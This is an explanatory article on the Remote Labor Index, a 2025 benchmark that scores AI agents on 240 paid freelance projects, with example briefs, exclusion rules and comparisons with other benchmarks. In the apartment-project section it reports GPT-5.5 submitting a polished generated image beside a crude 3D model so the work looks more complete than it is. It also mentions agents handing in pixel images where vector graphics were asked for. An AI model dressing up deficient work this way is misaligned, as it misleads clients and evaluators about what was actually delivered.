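# The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, the October 2025 test of AI agents

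## The October 2025 study and the terms it uses

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a set of 240 freelance projects and a scoring method for measuring how much paid computer work AI systems can finish on their own. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing services to AI developers, published it on 30 October 2025. The projects range from architectural drawings and product animations to browser games, sound effects and data dashboards. Clients had already paid freelancers to do most of them, and the AI's attempt is judged against the professional's finished work. In the first round of tests, the best system, an AI agent called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240, to a standard that a client would accept.

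Most of these jobs are fairly small. The median project cost $200 and took a professional 11.5 hours, about a day and a half of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the RLI, also mentions costs of over $10,000 and working times of over 100 hours. Those figures mark the upper end of the range, and most of the jobs the agents failed were much smaller.

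The paper has 47 authors, nearly all from the two organisations. Six share first authorship, including Mantas Mazeika and Alice Gatti of the Center for AI Safety. The senior authors include Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of Scale AI who had left the company before the paper came out. The partnership has continued. Scale's research arm, Scale Labs, runs the human evaluations, and both organisations keep a public table of results and add new models to it.

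### What the authors wanted to find out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions with known answers, such as graduate-level science questions. Others consist of programming problems, where a computer can run the submitted code to check whether it works. By 2025 AI systems were improving fast on both kinds, and Mazeika and colleagues wanted to know whether that progress carried over to paid work, such as producing a finished floor plan from a client's instructions.

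There are good reasons to doubt that an AI system that scores well on benchmarks can do ordinary work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, an account of tests at the research group Epoch AI, point out that people who write benchmarks often set the difficulty by what earlier AI systems could do, and pay less attention to how well humans do the same tasks. Benchmark writers also tend to pick tasks that are easy to grade, which excludes much ordinary work. And developers sometimes train a model to do well on a particular test.

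OpenAI had already tried to test AI on more realistic work with GDPval, released the same autumn as the RLI. It tests models on tasks from many professions, and the models came close to human quality on some common ones, such as writing, web searches and administrative work. Mazeika and colleagues accept that result but argue that it shows how far AI can help a worker with parts of a job, not whether AI can do a whole project from beginning to end.

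In February 2025, Samuel Miserendino and colleagues at OpenAI published SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance software jobs worth $1 million in total, which the RLI paper cites. The Center for AI Safety therefore slightly overstated the RLI's novelty when its announcement called the RLI the first benchmark to collect computer-based work projects from the real economy. The RLI was new in its range, because most of its projects come from trades other than software engineering, such as video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture.

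The Remote Labor Index is called an index because it is also meant to track automation over time. Statisticians track inflation by pricing the same basket of goods year after year. The index is designed to work similarly, by giving the same 240 projects to each new generation of AI systems and counting how many each can complete. The results are intended to give governments, businesses and researchers a common set of figures for debating AI and jobs.

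For the AI systems of October 2025, high test scores did not carry over to most of this work. However, the Remote Labor Index left out content writing and some related kinds of work, because AI could already do many such projects and including them would have revealed little. The systems would probably have completed a larger share of a sample that included them.

### AI agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It can write the code for a 3D model of a ring, but it can't run that code, save the file, or open it and see that the stone is floating above the band. An AI agent is a model set up to work through many steps by itself, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a desktop. The model reads the instructions and chooses an action, such as running a program. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result,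 and the model chooses the next action. This repeats until the model marks the job as done or runs out of time or money.

The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, files, instructions and limits. Some products, such as Manus and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, include both the model and the scaffold. For the other models in the October 2025 tests, the researchers supplied the scaffold. They ran some models in OpenHands, where a model works by typing commands, and others in a system built by Scale AI, where a model looks at screenshots and operates a mouse and keyboard.

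An RLI score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. The researchers tested GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, in both set-ups. It completed 1.7% of the 240 projects (four) when it typed commands and 0.8% (two) when it used the simulated desktop. That difference is too small to prove much about the scaffolds, but it is as large as some of the gaps between rival companies' models in the same results.

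This matters more when comparing scores over time, because the Center also improved the scaffolds when it tested newer models in 2026, as it explains in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The agents now had a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each piece of work so that the first could revise it. Some of the rise in scores since October 2025 may come from these changes rather than from the models, and the published results do not separate the two.

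### How a freelance marketplace works

Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire people for single jobs. A client publishes a job post, a short description of the work. Freelancers apply, and the client chooses among them using their profiles, which show details such as past jobs and earnings. The client and freelancer agree on either a fixed price for the whole job or an hourly rate.

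The client then supplies a brief, the text that tells the freelancer what to make and what to hand in. The brief often comes with input files, such as photographs, sketches, recordings or data. In one RLI project, the only input file was a voice recording, and the brief asked for an animated advertisement of about a minute to accompany the recording. The freelancer sends back the deliverable, which may be one file or a folder of files. The client can accept it, ask for changes or turn it down.

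Freelancing is a sizeable part of the labour market, though estimates vary by source. Upwork (2026) surveyed 2,400 skilled knowledge workers in the United States and reported that 38% of them freelanced, up from 28% a year earlier. The company has an interest in a high number, and the survey covered only skilled office and computer work, so the share among all workers could be quite different.

### Why freelance projects suited the test

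When Scale AI announced the RLI, it explained that the benchmark uses freelance projects because they have a clear brief, a price and a deliverable. The brief lets an AI agent start from nearly the same instructions as the human did. The price puts a value on the work, and in most cases a real client agreed to pay it. The deliverable shows what counts as good enough, which would otherwise be very hard to define for a logo or a piece of music.

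An employee's work is much harder to package in this way. Mazeika and colleagues considered organising their benchmark around O\*NET, a United States government-sponsored database that breaks occupations down into activities. But even its most detailed entries were things like "Read materials to determine needed actions", which nobody could give an AI agent as a task and then grade. The database describes the continuing duties of people in long-term jobs, whereas a freelance project has a beginning and an end.

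The choice also made the test strict. The agent had to "be the freelancer", in Scale AI's phrase, and complete the entire project. If an agent does most of an illustration well and a professional needs an hour to fix the rest, the work counts as a failure on the RLI, even though it could save the professional a day and many people use AI this way. The results are therefore evidence about whether AI can replace the person doing a project, but they show very little about how much time it saves someone who works alongside it.

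The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that depends on conversation with a client or on being part of a team, because such work can't be packaged as a brief and a folder of files.

### The automation rate

The main measure on the RLI is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's deliverable to be at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client. The "reasonable client" is an imagined person who ordered the work and wants what the brief describes. Evaluators were told to take that person's point of view to reduce the influence of their own tastes.

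The arithmetic is simple:

automation rate = projects that pass ÷ projects tested

Passing six of the 240 projects gives a rate of 2.5%, and one more pass would add about 0.4 percentage points. At such low rates, the agents' ranking depends on a few projects.

Projects receive no partial credit, so if a brief asks for five short animations and an agent delivers four good ones, the project almost certainly counts as zero. This makes the automation rate hard to compare with scores from tests that award points for each requirement. For example, Hong and colleagues gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, and the best models earned 65% of the available points on average. A model could earn that score without producing any work that an employer would use unchanged.

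Every project also carries the same weight, so a $200 job counts as much as a $10,000 one. An automation rate of 2.5% therefore does not mean that AI could earn 2.5% of the money clients paid for these projects, let alone replace 2.5% of freelancers, who also find clients, talk to them and revise work after complaints.

In its October 2025 announcement, Scale AI concluded that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation. That was a reasonable reading of what agents could do at the time, but one round of tests could not show how quickly they would improve. By July 2026, the best published automation rate had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety.

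## What one project contains, with examples

Each project in the Remote Labor Index consists of a brief, a folder of input files and a human deliverable, the finished work that a professional made from them. Mazeika and colleagues also recorded how many hours the work took and how much it cost. The professional who did the job supplied nearly all of this, including the brief and the input files.

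This was a sensible way to get complete briefs, because someone who has finished a job knows what information it took. But a brief may differ from the client's first message. Although the researchers kept the client's wording where they could, a freelancer looking back on a job could add details that the client settled only later, in a call or messages. Some briefs are so detailed that this seems likely.

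### The brief and its folders

The researchers gave every brief the same three headings when they cleaned up the material. "Work description" covers the job, "Provided material" lists the input files and what each one shows, and "Deliverables" lists the files to hand in, usually with their formats.

The four briefs that Mazeika and colleagues print at length include no budget or deadline. A freelancer would normally know both and could use them to judge how much polish the client expected. An AI agent has only the brief and the input files.

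The ten public projects show how all this looks on a computer. On the download page, the Center for AI Safety's *The RLI public set*, the project folders run from public_001 to public_010, and each contains:

- `project/brief.md`, the brief, as a plain text file
- `project/inputs/`, the input files
- `human_deliverable/`, the professional's finished work

The agent does not receive the third folder. The inputs folder can be empty, and the researchers told some agents that this meant there was no further information to find.

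Fewer than 20 of the 240 projects also have a short note for the evaluators. Sometimes a freelancer delivered extras that the researchers left out of the brief, and the note tells evaluators to ignore them so that an agent isn't marked down for omitting them.

The input files contain little besides what the worker needs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, that this is unusual for office work. They contrast the RLI with APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and corporate law tasks in which the agent has to find the relevant documents among duplicates and half-finished files from unrelated projects. They think the RLI's tidy folders are more realistic for freelancing, since a freelancer who takes on a single job starts with little background.

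### The earbuds animations

A client had a new design for wireless earbuds and wanted five short animations for marketing. The input files are five still images. Three show the earbuds from the front, back and top, one shows how the battery comes out, and one shows the charging case. The animator must deliver the five clips as MP4 videos and 3D models of the earbuds and case in a format such as FBX, which most 3D programs can open.

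The client listed four features to show off: the soft silicone tips, the stem that detaches for battery replacement, the charging case, and the left and right markings. The animator has to choose a subject for the fifth clip. The client gave no length beyond "short" and didn't specify a background or visual style.

Much of the difficulty comes before the animation starts. Three views of a small curved object don't fully determine its shape, so the animator has to work out the rest, including how the stem and the battery fit together. Then each surface needs a material that reflects light correctly, so that silicone looks soft and plastic looks hard. The animator can reuse the finished model in all five clips, but any mistake in it will appear in every clip.

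An AI agent could skip the modelling and have a video generator produce each clip directly from the images. The client would then get no 3D models, and the earbuds could change shape between clips. The Washington Post (2026) found that the earbuds did change appearance between clips in the version by Manus. Graham Neubig, who studies AI agents at Carnegie Mellon University, told the newspaper that a person would do such a job in 3D software with a visual interface, whereas a chatbot usually tries to produce the object by writing code.

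The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on this project, according to Brand and Burnham. That averages 12 hours for each of the five clips, including modelling.

### The apartment and its bathroom

In this project the client wanted a new bathroom and a choice of furniture layouts for a whole apartment. The 12 input files are all images, including a scanned floor plan of the kind found in a land register, a larger plan of the bathroom, photographs of the existing bathroom, and a sheet of additional measurements. The floor plan labels each room with a number and an area, so the brief explains that room 26 is the kitchen, 26a the living room, 26b the veranda, and so on. The brief also mentions a door between the living room and the veranda, which is marked on the sheet of measurements.

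The list of things to hand in is much longer:

- three designs for the bathroom, each with at least three realistic views (including one from above), a sheet that combines the views with samples of the materials, separate images of the wall finishes, and a 3D model in two formats
- six furniture layouts for the apartment, each as a PDF with dimensions, and a single CAD file with all six
- four technical plans for whichever layout the designer chooses as the final one, covering the ceiling and lighting, the toilet installation, the electrical points, and the floor finishes
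- a clean CAD tracing of the original floor plan, to scale

In a computer-aided design (CAD) drawing, every wall has exact coordinates, so a builder can measure distances and an architect can change the plan. The list includes at least 25 files, not counting the wall finishes and the 3D models.

These files must all agree. The client had already decided where the wall-mounted toilet would go, so it must be in the same place in all three bathroom designs and on the installation plan. If the designer traces a wall 10 cm out of position, the error carries over into every furniture layout. The original plan is in metres, but the client asked for furniture sizes and clearances in feet and inches. The designer also needs to know the conventions of several trades. The lighting plan, for example, needs fixture symbols, mounting heights and a legend. The client left the circuit planning to an electrician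 and the on-site check of all dimensions to the contractor.

Because a project requires so many files, an agent can look more successful than it is. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude and malformed 3D model.

Brand and Burnham report that the job took 22 hours and was the most expensive in the public set. That is less than an hour per file, probably because most of the drawings build on the first one. Once the designer has an accurate tracing of the apartment, the layouts and technical plans can all start from copies of it.

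### The "Mega Merge" web game

Mega Merge is a puzzle game played in a web browser. The client wanted it to resemble the Watermelon Game, a popular Japanese game, but with some features of its own. In the Watermelon Game, the player drops fruit into a box. When two identical fruits touch, they merge into a bigger one, and the player tries to make the biggest fruit before the box fills up.

The brief is a long written specification. The game has to work in four major browsers, on computers and phones, by mouse or touch, and without a download. Objects should fall naturally and bounce slightly when they land. The client suggested handling the physics with either matter.js, a free code library, or the physics feature of Construct 3, a program for making games. The screen has to show the score, the next item and where it will fall, with buttons to pause and restart. The client also wanted relaxing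 music throughout and different sounds for an object dropping into the box and for two objects merging. The files have to total less than 5 MB so that the game loads quickly.

An experienced developer would find most of these requirements routine, but some of them conflict. A minute of uncompressed stereo music at CD quality takes about 10 MB, twice the limit for the whole game, so the developer has to compress the music heavily or use a short loop, and also keep the artwork files small.

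Other requirements depend on how the game sounds and looks to a player. The client asked for a "satisfying" sound when objects drop, which can't be checked just by running the code. Simulated objects in a pile can also jitter or slide in ways that look wrong even when the program has no errors. Somebody has to play the game with the sound on, adjust it and play it again, preferably on a phone too. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents were bad at this kind of checking, and that this caused many of their failures.

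The developer hands in all the code, images and audio, sorted into folders. The Washington Post describes a web game from the RLI that a human made for $1,485, more than seven times the median project price. The client had asked for a brewing theme. The game may well be Mega Merge, but the newspaper does not name it.

### The World Happiness dashboard

The only input file for this project is a spreadsheet from the 2021 *World Happiness Report*, an annual ranking of countries by how people rate their own lives. The spreadsheet lists each country's overall score and its components. The client wanted an interactive web page where visitors could explore why some countries score higher than others.

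The page needs two charts. The first is a world map that shades each country by its score, and visitors can point at or click on a country to see its name and exact value. The second chart, beside or below the map, breaks the scores down into their components. The client suggested stacked bars or a spider chart, which plots several values on axes that spread out from a central point. When a visitor selects a country on the map, the second chart must highlight it. The design should be easy to use and suit the theme of happiness. The page and any code libraries it needs must come in one package that the client can put on their own server.

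This project suits current AI systems much better than the earbuds project does. The input is a table, the output is code, and anyone can test most of the requirements by clicking around the page. Mazeika and colleagues list interactive data visualisations among the few kinds of work that agents did well.

The spreadsheet of scores contains no country outlines, so the developer has to get them from another source and match them to the spreadsheet's rows. If the two sources spell a country's name differently, that country may stay blank on the map. The Washington Post found countries with missing data in the AI versions, along with overlapping text and legends in the wrong colours. Mismatched names could explain the missing data, though the article does not give the cause.

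### Four more projects

In the engagement ring project, the client had a ring with an emerald-cut stone, which is rectangular with trimmed corners, and wanted the same ring with a marquise-cut stone, a long oval with a point at each end. The designer receives a reference photograph with a table of specifications. According to the Center for AI Safety, the designer has to produce a new 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

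Scale AI describes what is apparently the same job as changing the cut of the diamond in a supplied image. The 3D model makes the job harder than the photo editing this description suggests. Small metal prongs hold the stone in place, and prongs positioned for the corners of a rectangle won't grip a pointed oval, so the designer has to rework the setting while keeping the rest of the ring recognisably the same. The best AI version from 2026 fell short on the setting, with simple rounded prongs that the Center considered unprofessional.

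The animated advertisement that starts from only a voice recording was for a tree-care company, which the brief calls Skyline Tree Services. The client wanted flat 2D animation about trimming, pruning, stump removal and tree health. Mazeika and colleagues summarise the requested style as bold lettering, natural colours, icons and subtle character movement. With no storyboard or artwork, the animator has to plan the scenes by listening, so that a stump is on screen when the narrator gets to stump removal. An agent that can't take in audio directly must first transcribe the recording and note when each sentence begins to keep the pictures in time with the words.

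The Halloween advertisements are far simpler. The client supplied pictures of recipes and wanted two playful Facebook ads using them. Each ad had to announce a "Spooktacular Sale" with 20% off sitewide and give the coupon code SPOOKY20. An image generator can do most of this in one step, and it is easy to check whether the dishes appear and the code is correct. Manus completed this project successfully.

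In the last example, a client wanted a new arrangement of the song "Singing in the Rain" for specific instruments. Brand and Burnham report that the material provided was a link to a YouTube video, so the arranger has to pick out the melody and chords by ear and then decide which instrument plays what, within each one's range. The second step depends on the first, and the Center for AI Safety names transcribing music as something that skilled people do quickly and that AI still can't do. The arrangement took the freelancer 30 hours.

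### The ten public projects

The download page for the public set identifies the ten projects only by number. Brand and Burnham, who examined the set, name three of them: the earbuds, the apartment and the "Singing in the Rain" arrangement. Mega Merge and the happiness dashboard are probably among the other seven, because their briefs have been published at length and the researchers keep the remaining 230 projects private so that AI developers can't train on them. The ring and the two sets of advertisements may also be public, but their published descriptions are shorter and reveal less.

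All three projects that Brand and Burnham name took longer than the RLI's median of 11.5 hours. The apartment project took almost twice the median time, and the earbuds project took more than five times the median. Brand and Burnham attribute this to the "fiddly details" of multimedia work, which people need time to get right.

The examples that appear most often in articles about the RLI are therefore bigger than a typical project. Mazeika and colleagues briefly mention some smaller jobs, such as making sound effects for a retro video game, separating the vocals from the instruments on a track, and combining voice-overs with intro and outro music. These seem much closer to a $200 job than a set of product animations does.

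### File types

Mazeika and colleagues found that the RLI's projects involve a much wider variety of file types than earlier benchmarks of this kind, counting both the inputs and the human deliverables. According to *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Scale Labs' page of current results, the deliverables alone come in dozens of file types. By contrast, Brand and Burnham note that about 90% of the tasks in APEX-Agents end in a written answer and that the output in GDPval is typically a Microsoft Office file.

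The evaluators examine all the work in a browser-based viewer, and every input file and human deliverable has to open in it. The researchers converted some files to compatible formats, such as Adobe Illustrator drawings to layered PDFs, and extended the viewer when a project included a new file type. The viewer's list of supported formats is therefore a good guide to what the projects contain, although some of those formats may not appear in any project.

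| Kind of file | Some supported formats | Example from the projects above |
|---|---|---|
| Video | MP4, MOV, AVI | The earbuds clips |
| Audio | WAV, MP3, MIDI | The tree-care voiceover |
| 3D models | FBX, OBJ, STL | The earbuds and their case |
| CAD and building plans | DWG, DXF, RVT | The tracing of the apartment |
| Images and graphics | JPG, PNG, SVG, PSD | The Halloween recipe pictures |
| Documents and data | PDF, DOCX, XLS, CSV | The happiness scores |
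| Websites and code | HTML, CSS, JavaScript | Mega Merge |

The viewer can also open databases and even decks of flashcards for Anki, a program for memorising facts.

The format is often part of what the client is paying for. A CAD drawing of a floor plan lets the client move walls and take reliable measurements, which a JPG does not, though the two can look identical on a screen. Designers usually draw logos as vector graphics, which consist of lines and curves and stay sharp at any size. An ordinary image consists of pixels and blurs when enlarged for a shop sign. Image generators typically produce pixel images, and Mazeika and colleagues trained their evaluators to watch for AI agents that submitted them when the client had explicitly asked for vector graphics.

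## Which kinds of work were included and which were left out

The Remote Labor Index concentrates on design, media and architecture. It also includes some data analysis, translation, market research and contract law, but hardly any writing and no bookkeeping or network administration. The researchers ruled out some kinds of work in advance, mostly because they would have been hard to package as projects or to judge, but they left out most writing because AI could already do much of it.

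### The categories in the final set

Upwork sorts freelance jobs into 12 broad groups, which it divides into 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the projects by the same scheme and list these categories for the final set:

| Upwork group | Categories with projects in the RLI |
|---|---|
| Design and Creative | Video & Animation; Graphic & Editorial Design; Presentation Design; Audio & Music Production; Product Design; Art & Illustration; Branding & Logo Design; NFT, AR/VR & Game Art |
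| Engineering and Architecture | 3D Modeling & CAD; Building & Landscape Architecture; Interior & Trade Show Design |
| Web, Mobile, and Software Development | Game Design & Development; Web Development; Web & Mobile Design |
| Data Science and Analytics | Data Analysis & Testing; Data Extraction/ETL |
| Admin Support | Data Entry & Transcription Services; Market Research & Product Reviews |
| Translation | Translation & Localization Services; Language Tutoring & Interpretation |
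| Accounting and Consulting | Management Consulting & Analysis |
| Legal | Corporate & Contract Law |

An NFT is a digital collectible, and AR and VR stand for augmented and virtual reality. ETL ("extract, transform, load") means taking data from one system and reshaping it for another.

Video, CAD, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture are among the seven largest categories. Music composition makes up about 6% of the projects, or roughly 14. Mazeika and colleagues count it separately from other audio work when they show the largest categories, because composing differs so much from jobs like editing and mixing. The 240 projects fall into 22 categories, an average of about 11 each. The largest categories have more than that, so many of the others must have fewer, and the set is a poor measure of how well AI does contract law or translation in particular.

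Upwork's categories don't always match how people describe a job. 2D and 3D animation are both in Video & Animation, so the tree-care advertisement and the earbuds clips probably share a category, even though the earbuds job also requires 3D models. Upwork counts game programming as software and game art as design. Dashboards have no category of their own, and the World Happiness page could be either data analysis or web development.

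Mazeika and colleagues also claim substantial coverage of marketing and operations, but these are harder to find in the list, which has nothing from Upwork's Sales and Marketing group. They may be thinking of projects like the Halloween advertisements, which are marketing material but would normally count as graphic design on Upwork.

### Why the authors chose Upwork's scheme over O\*NET

Mazeika and colleagues rejected O\*NET, the US government-sponsored database of occupations, because it describes long-term jobs rather than freelance projects and would have made the RLI's coverage look better than it was.

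One of O\*NET's most detailed entries is "Retrieve information from electronic sources", which covers both a translator looking up a legal term and an architect checking a building code. A benchmark could therefore match many O\*NET entries while testing only a few kinds of work.

Other researchers do measure coverage by activity. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* describes a comparison in which GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, covered 47.8% of human work activities, more than any other benchmark. All the benchmarks together covered 56.5%. If these activities are as generic as the O\*NET entry above, the benchmarks probably cover a smaller share of distinct kinds of work.

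Upwork's categories are closer to what a client would order, such as a logo or a floor plan, but they are uneven. Chemical Engineering and Web Development are one category each, regardless of how many jobs clients post in them. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that most categories also combine several distinct kinds of work.

### The nine exclusion rules

Before hiring freelancers to supply projects, the researchers removed the Upwork categories that broke any of nine rules. The forum and shop examples below are illustrations, and the others come from Mazeika and colleagues.

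| Rule | Example of work it excludes |
|---|---|
| The work needs no physical labour | Local photography |
| Most jobs are projects with an end, not continuing roles | Moderating a client's online forum every week |
| One freelancer can do the work alone | Project management |
| The work needs no contact with the client | Tutoring |
| The work needs no access to the client's live services | Testing a client's website for faults |
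| The work involves no unauthorised scraping (automated copying of data from websites) | Copying prices from a shop that forbids bots |
| Evaluators can judge the result on the spot | Search engine optimisation |
| The category is not one the researchers chose to drop because AI already does it well or because it involves private data | Content writing; most legal work |
| The result opens in a web-based viewer | Desktop applications |

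Most of these exclusions are practical. For example, nobody can tell whether search engine optimisation has moved a website up the search results until the search engine has responded to the changes. The scraping rule also protects websites with few visitors, even those that don't forbid bots.

The researchers dropped content writing for a different reason, which was how well AI does the work. They could have packaged and judged a blog post more easily than most of the projects they kept.

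They excluded these 18 categories entirely:

- Accounting and Consulting: Personal & Professional Coaching; Recruiting & Human Resources
- Admin Support: Project Management
- Customer Service: Community Management & Tagging; Customer Service & Tech Support
- Design and Creative: Performing Arts; Photography
- Legal: International & Immigration Law; Public Law
- Sales and Marketing: Digital Marketing; Marketing, PR & Brand Strategy
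- Web, Mobile, and Software Development: Desktop Application Development; Mobile Development; Product Management & Scrum; QA Testing
- Writing: Content Writing; Professional & Business Writing; Sales & Marketing Copywriting

The Remote Labor Index excluded every writing category except Editing & Proofreading Services, which doesn't appear in the final list of categories. Other categories contain a little writing, since the agents' successes included some report writing.

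The final list includes Language Tutoring & Interpretation, although tutoring is the paper's example of work that requires contact with a client. The rule excludes only work that inherently requires such contact, so a tutor could perhaps have supplied a written course or flashcards.

### Counts that disagree

The paper gives the number of eligible categories as 43 in the main text and 45 in the appendix, but subtracting the 18 excluded categories from the total of 64 leaves 46. The list of exclusions may be missing a legal category. Mazeika and colleagues write that they excluded most legal categories, yet they list only two of Upwork's four. If they also excluded Finance & Tax Law and forgot to list it, 45 would be correct, but that wouldn't explain the 43.

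The paper gives a total of 23 categories for the final set, but its appendix appears to name only 22. The version of Upwork's scheme printed in the same appendix treats two of these, Graphic & Editorial Design and Presentation Design, as one category, which would make the count 21. The list may be missing a category, since the paper also says the projects come from nine of Upwork's broad groups and the named categories belong to only eight. Or someone may have counted "NFT, AR/VR & Game Art" as two categories because of the comma.

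This means the often-repeated "23 of 64 categories" is approximate and the real share is around a third, but it doesn't change any agent's score.

### Eligible work that never made it in

The exclusion rules explain less than half of what is missing. Taking away both the 18 excluded categories and the ones in the final set leaves 25 categories that the published list of exclusions would have allowed but that have no projects. They include:

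- accounting, bookkeeping and financial planning
- virtual assistance
- machine learning and e-commerce development
- chemical, civil, electrical and mechanical engineering
- all five categories of IT and networking

Brand and Burnham think the set leans towards multimedia because evaluators had to be able to judge the results by eye or ear. This probably explains the lack of IT work, since there is little to see in a correctly configured server. It doesn't explain the lack of bookkeeping, because the evaluators' viewer opens spreadsheets and PDFs, and a set of accounts is easier to check than a piece of music. Privacy may have been a bigger obstacle to including bookkeeping, since a client's accounts are full of sensitive details.

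Mazeika and colleagues say that their reviews "slightly shifted" the distribution of projects and that the result is still highly representative of remote knowledge work. "Slightly" seems too weak, because more than half of the eligible categories ended up with no projects.

### How well the set represents freelance work

Scale AI made a similar claim when it announced the benchmark, describing freelance projects as a "true distribution" of complete, valuable tasks. The researchers advertised once for each eligible category, which was a good way to get variety but didn't reproduce the market's proportions. To do that, they would have had to draw Upwork jobs at random, so that common kinds of work came up more often than rare ones.

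The best evidence offered that the RLI is representative is a comparison of project types. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model sort the RLI's briefs and GDPval's tasks into software engineering, research and writing, and everything else. They sorted the tasks in HCAST, a benchmark of software work, by hand. GDPval and HCAST, both older benchmarks, consisted mainly of software, research and writing, while the RLI was much more varied and looked closer to the mix of work on Upwork.

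For Upwork, however, the model classified only the names of the 64 categories. Each category counted once, regardless of how many jobs it had, so Web Development had the same weight as Physical Sciences. According to the paper's appendix, a count of actual jobs would lean more towards software. The comparison therefore supports the paper's claim that earlier benchmarks neglected most kinds of freelance work, but it doesn't show that the RLI contains these kinds in the right proportions.

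The shortage of software projects probably lowers the scores, because AI systems are better at writing code than at most of the work in the RLI. Leaving out content writing lowers them too. Mazeika and colleagues say that they excluded writing only as a category, and never dropped an individual project from another category because an AI had solved it. This is a fair answer to any suspicion that they kept only the projects AI failed, but excluding a whole category because AI does it well has much the same effect on the average.

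A hypothetical example shows how much leaving out writing projects could matter. If the researchers had added 24 of them and Manus, the best agent in October 2025, had completed half, it would have passed 18 of 264 projects instead of six of 240. Its automation rate would have been 6.8% instead of 2.5%, which is still low but nearly three times the published rate. The omission matters less as scores rise. An agent with the best rate from July 2026, 15.8%, would have reached about 23% if it had completed all 24.

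The choice made sense for a test meant to track progress, but it makes the 2.5% figure a poor estimate of how much freelance work AI can do today. People have quoted the figure as if it were such an estimate.

### Work with clients and teams

The lack of conversations with clients, by contrast, biases the results in favor of the agents. An agent that was very bad at asking questions or revising a draft could still get a perfect score.

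Brand and Burnham's main objection to the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents is that the tasks are so self-contained that even very high scores wouldn't show that AI can take over whole jobs. Workers also have to follow a company's policies and fit in with its plans, which none of the three benchmarks tests. If AI does score highly, Brand and Burnham expect professionals to spend less time producing work and more time delegating it to AI and checking the results, as programmers already do. They also note that the Remote Labor Index contains far less than the full range of remote labour.

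Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with an automation rate of 100% might still do worse than people at the kinds of work the index leaves out.

The RLI's creators argue that it could be informative even about jobs it doesn't include. A calculator automated one task, and the people who used to do sums by hand could move on to work that it couldn't do. An AI that could do all current remote work, without having been tuned to the test, would probably need general abilities like a person's, and could use them to learn new jobs too. This argument is reasonable for an AI that can do all remote work, but weaker for one that has passed only the RLI's 240 projects, because the RLI doesn't test the general ability to work out what a client wants.

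Most other benchmarks are narrower still. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* names the RLI among the few that go beyond small, tightly defined tasks. The article also mentions polling showing that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

### Where other benchmarks get their tasks

SWE-Lancer is the benchmark most similar to the RLI in the source of its tasks, since both use work that clients paid for. GDPval and APEX-Agents use tasks that experts wrote specifically for those benchmarks.

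| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| RLI | Mostly past freelance jobs | Mainly design, media and architecture |
| SWE-Lancer | Past freelance jobs | Software engineering |
| GDPval | Written by experts | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing tasks |
| APEX-Agents | Written by experts | Investment banking, management consulting and corporate law |

OpenAI built GDPval from national statistics. Brand and Burnham write that it began with the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total. One task is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer, using a spreadsheet of prices and the relevant international standards. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks to the public with *GDPval*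 (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark.

This method gives GDPval a better claim than the RLI to cover the economy as a whole, including the salaried jobs that most people have. But nobody ordered the work, so an expert who invents a task has to guess what a real request would look like, and may leave out the awkward details that make real jobs hard.

APEX-Agents has 480 tasks. Mercor developed it with Box and Harvey, according to the company's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. In one task, the agent must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The makers of APEX-Agents used language models to help make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham can't tell how far this moved the tasks away from ordinary professional work. The RLI has a milder version of the same problem, since it left out a kind of work that was easy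 for AI.

Because the benchmarks overlap so little, they can give very different impressions of AI. The highest score on Mercor's *The GDPval leaderboard* is 79.9%, about five times the best RLI result from July 2026. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes this sort of gap to the content and context of the tasks. Language models are much better suited to writing a research report than to making a product animation. The RLI's projects also took people about four times as long on average as GDPval's tasks.

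### Changing demand on Upwork in 2026

The RLI leaves out much of the work AI does best, which is where any replacement of freelancers should show up first. Ramp Economics Lab's *AI's First Substitution* summarises a study by Ryan Stevens, who tracked firms' spending on freelance marketplaces and AI providers from 2021 to 2025 and found that businesses were moving money from freelancers to AI. The article lists writing a blog post, designing a logo and fixing code as typical freelance tasks. The RLI excluded blog posts but included logos, which were among the few things agents did well on it in 2025.

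Counts of job posts support the same conclusion. The most detailed come from the data firm Vollna and appear in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about how hard it has become to earn extra money by freelancing. By Vollna's count, Upwork posts fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, including by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking and 20% in translation. The RLI has almost no writing, no IT and networking projects and only some translation. An agent's poor score on the RLI is therefore compatible with a sharp drop in demand for other kinds of work on Upwork.

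Posts kept falling in the first half of 2026, by 19.1% overall and by 29.3% for entry-level work. Upwork told investors that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu. More than half of the RLI's projects cost less than $500. Price alone is evidently a poor guide to what AI can do, because a translation and an animation can both cost $200 but differ greatly in difficulty for a language model.

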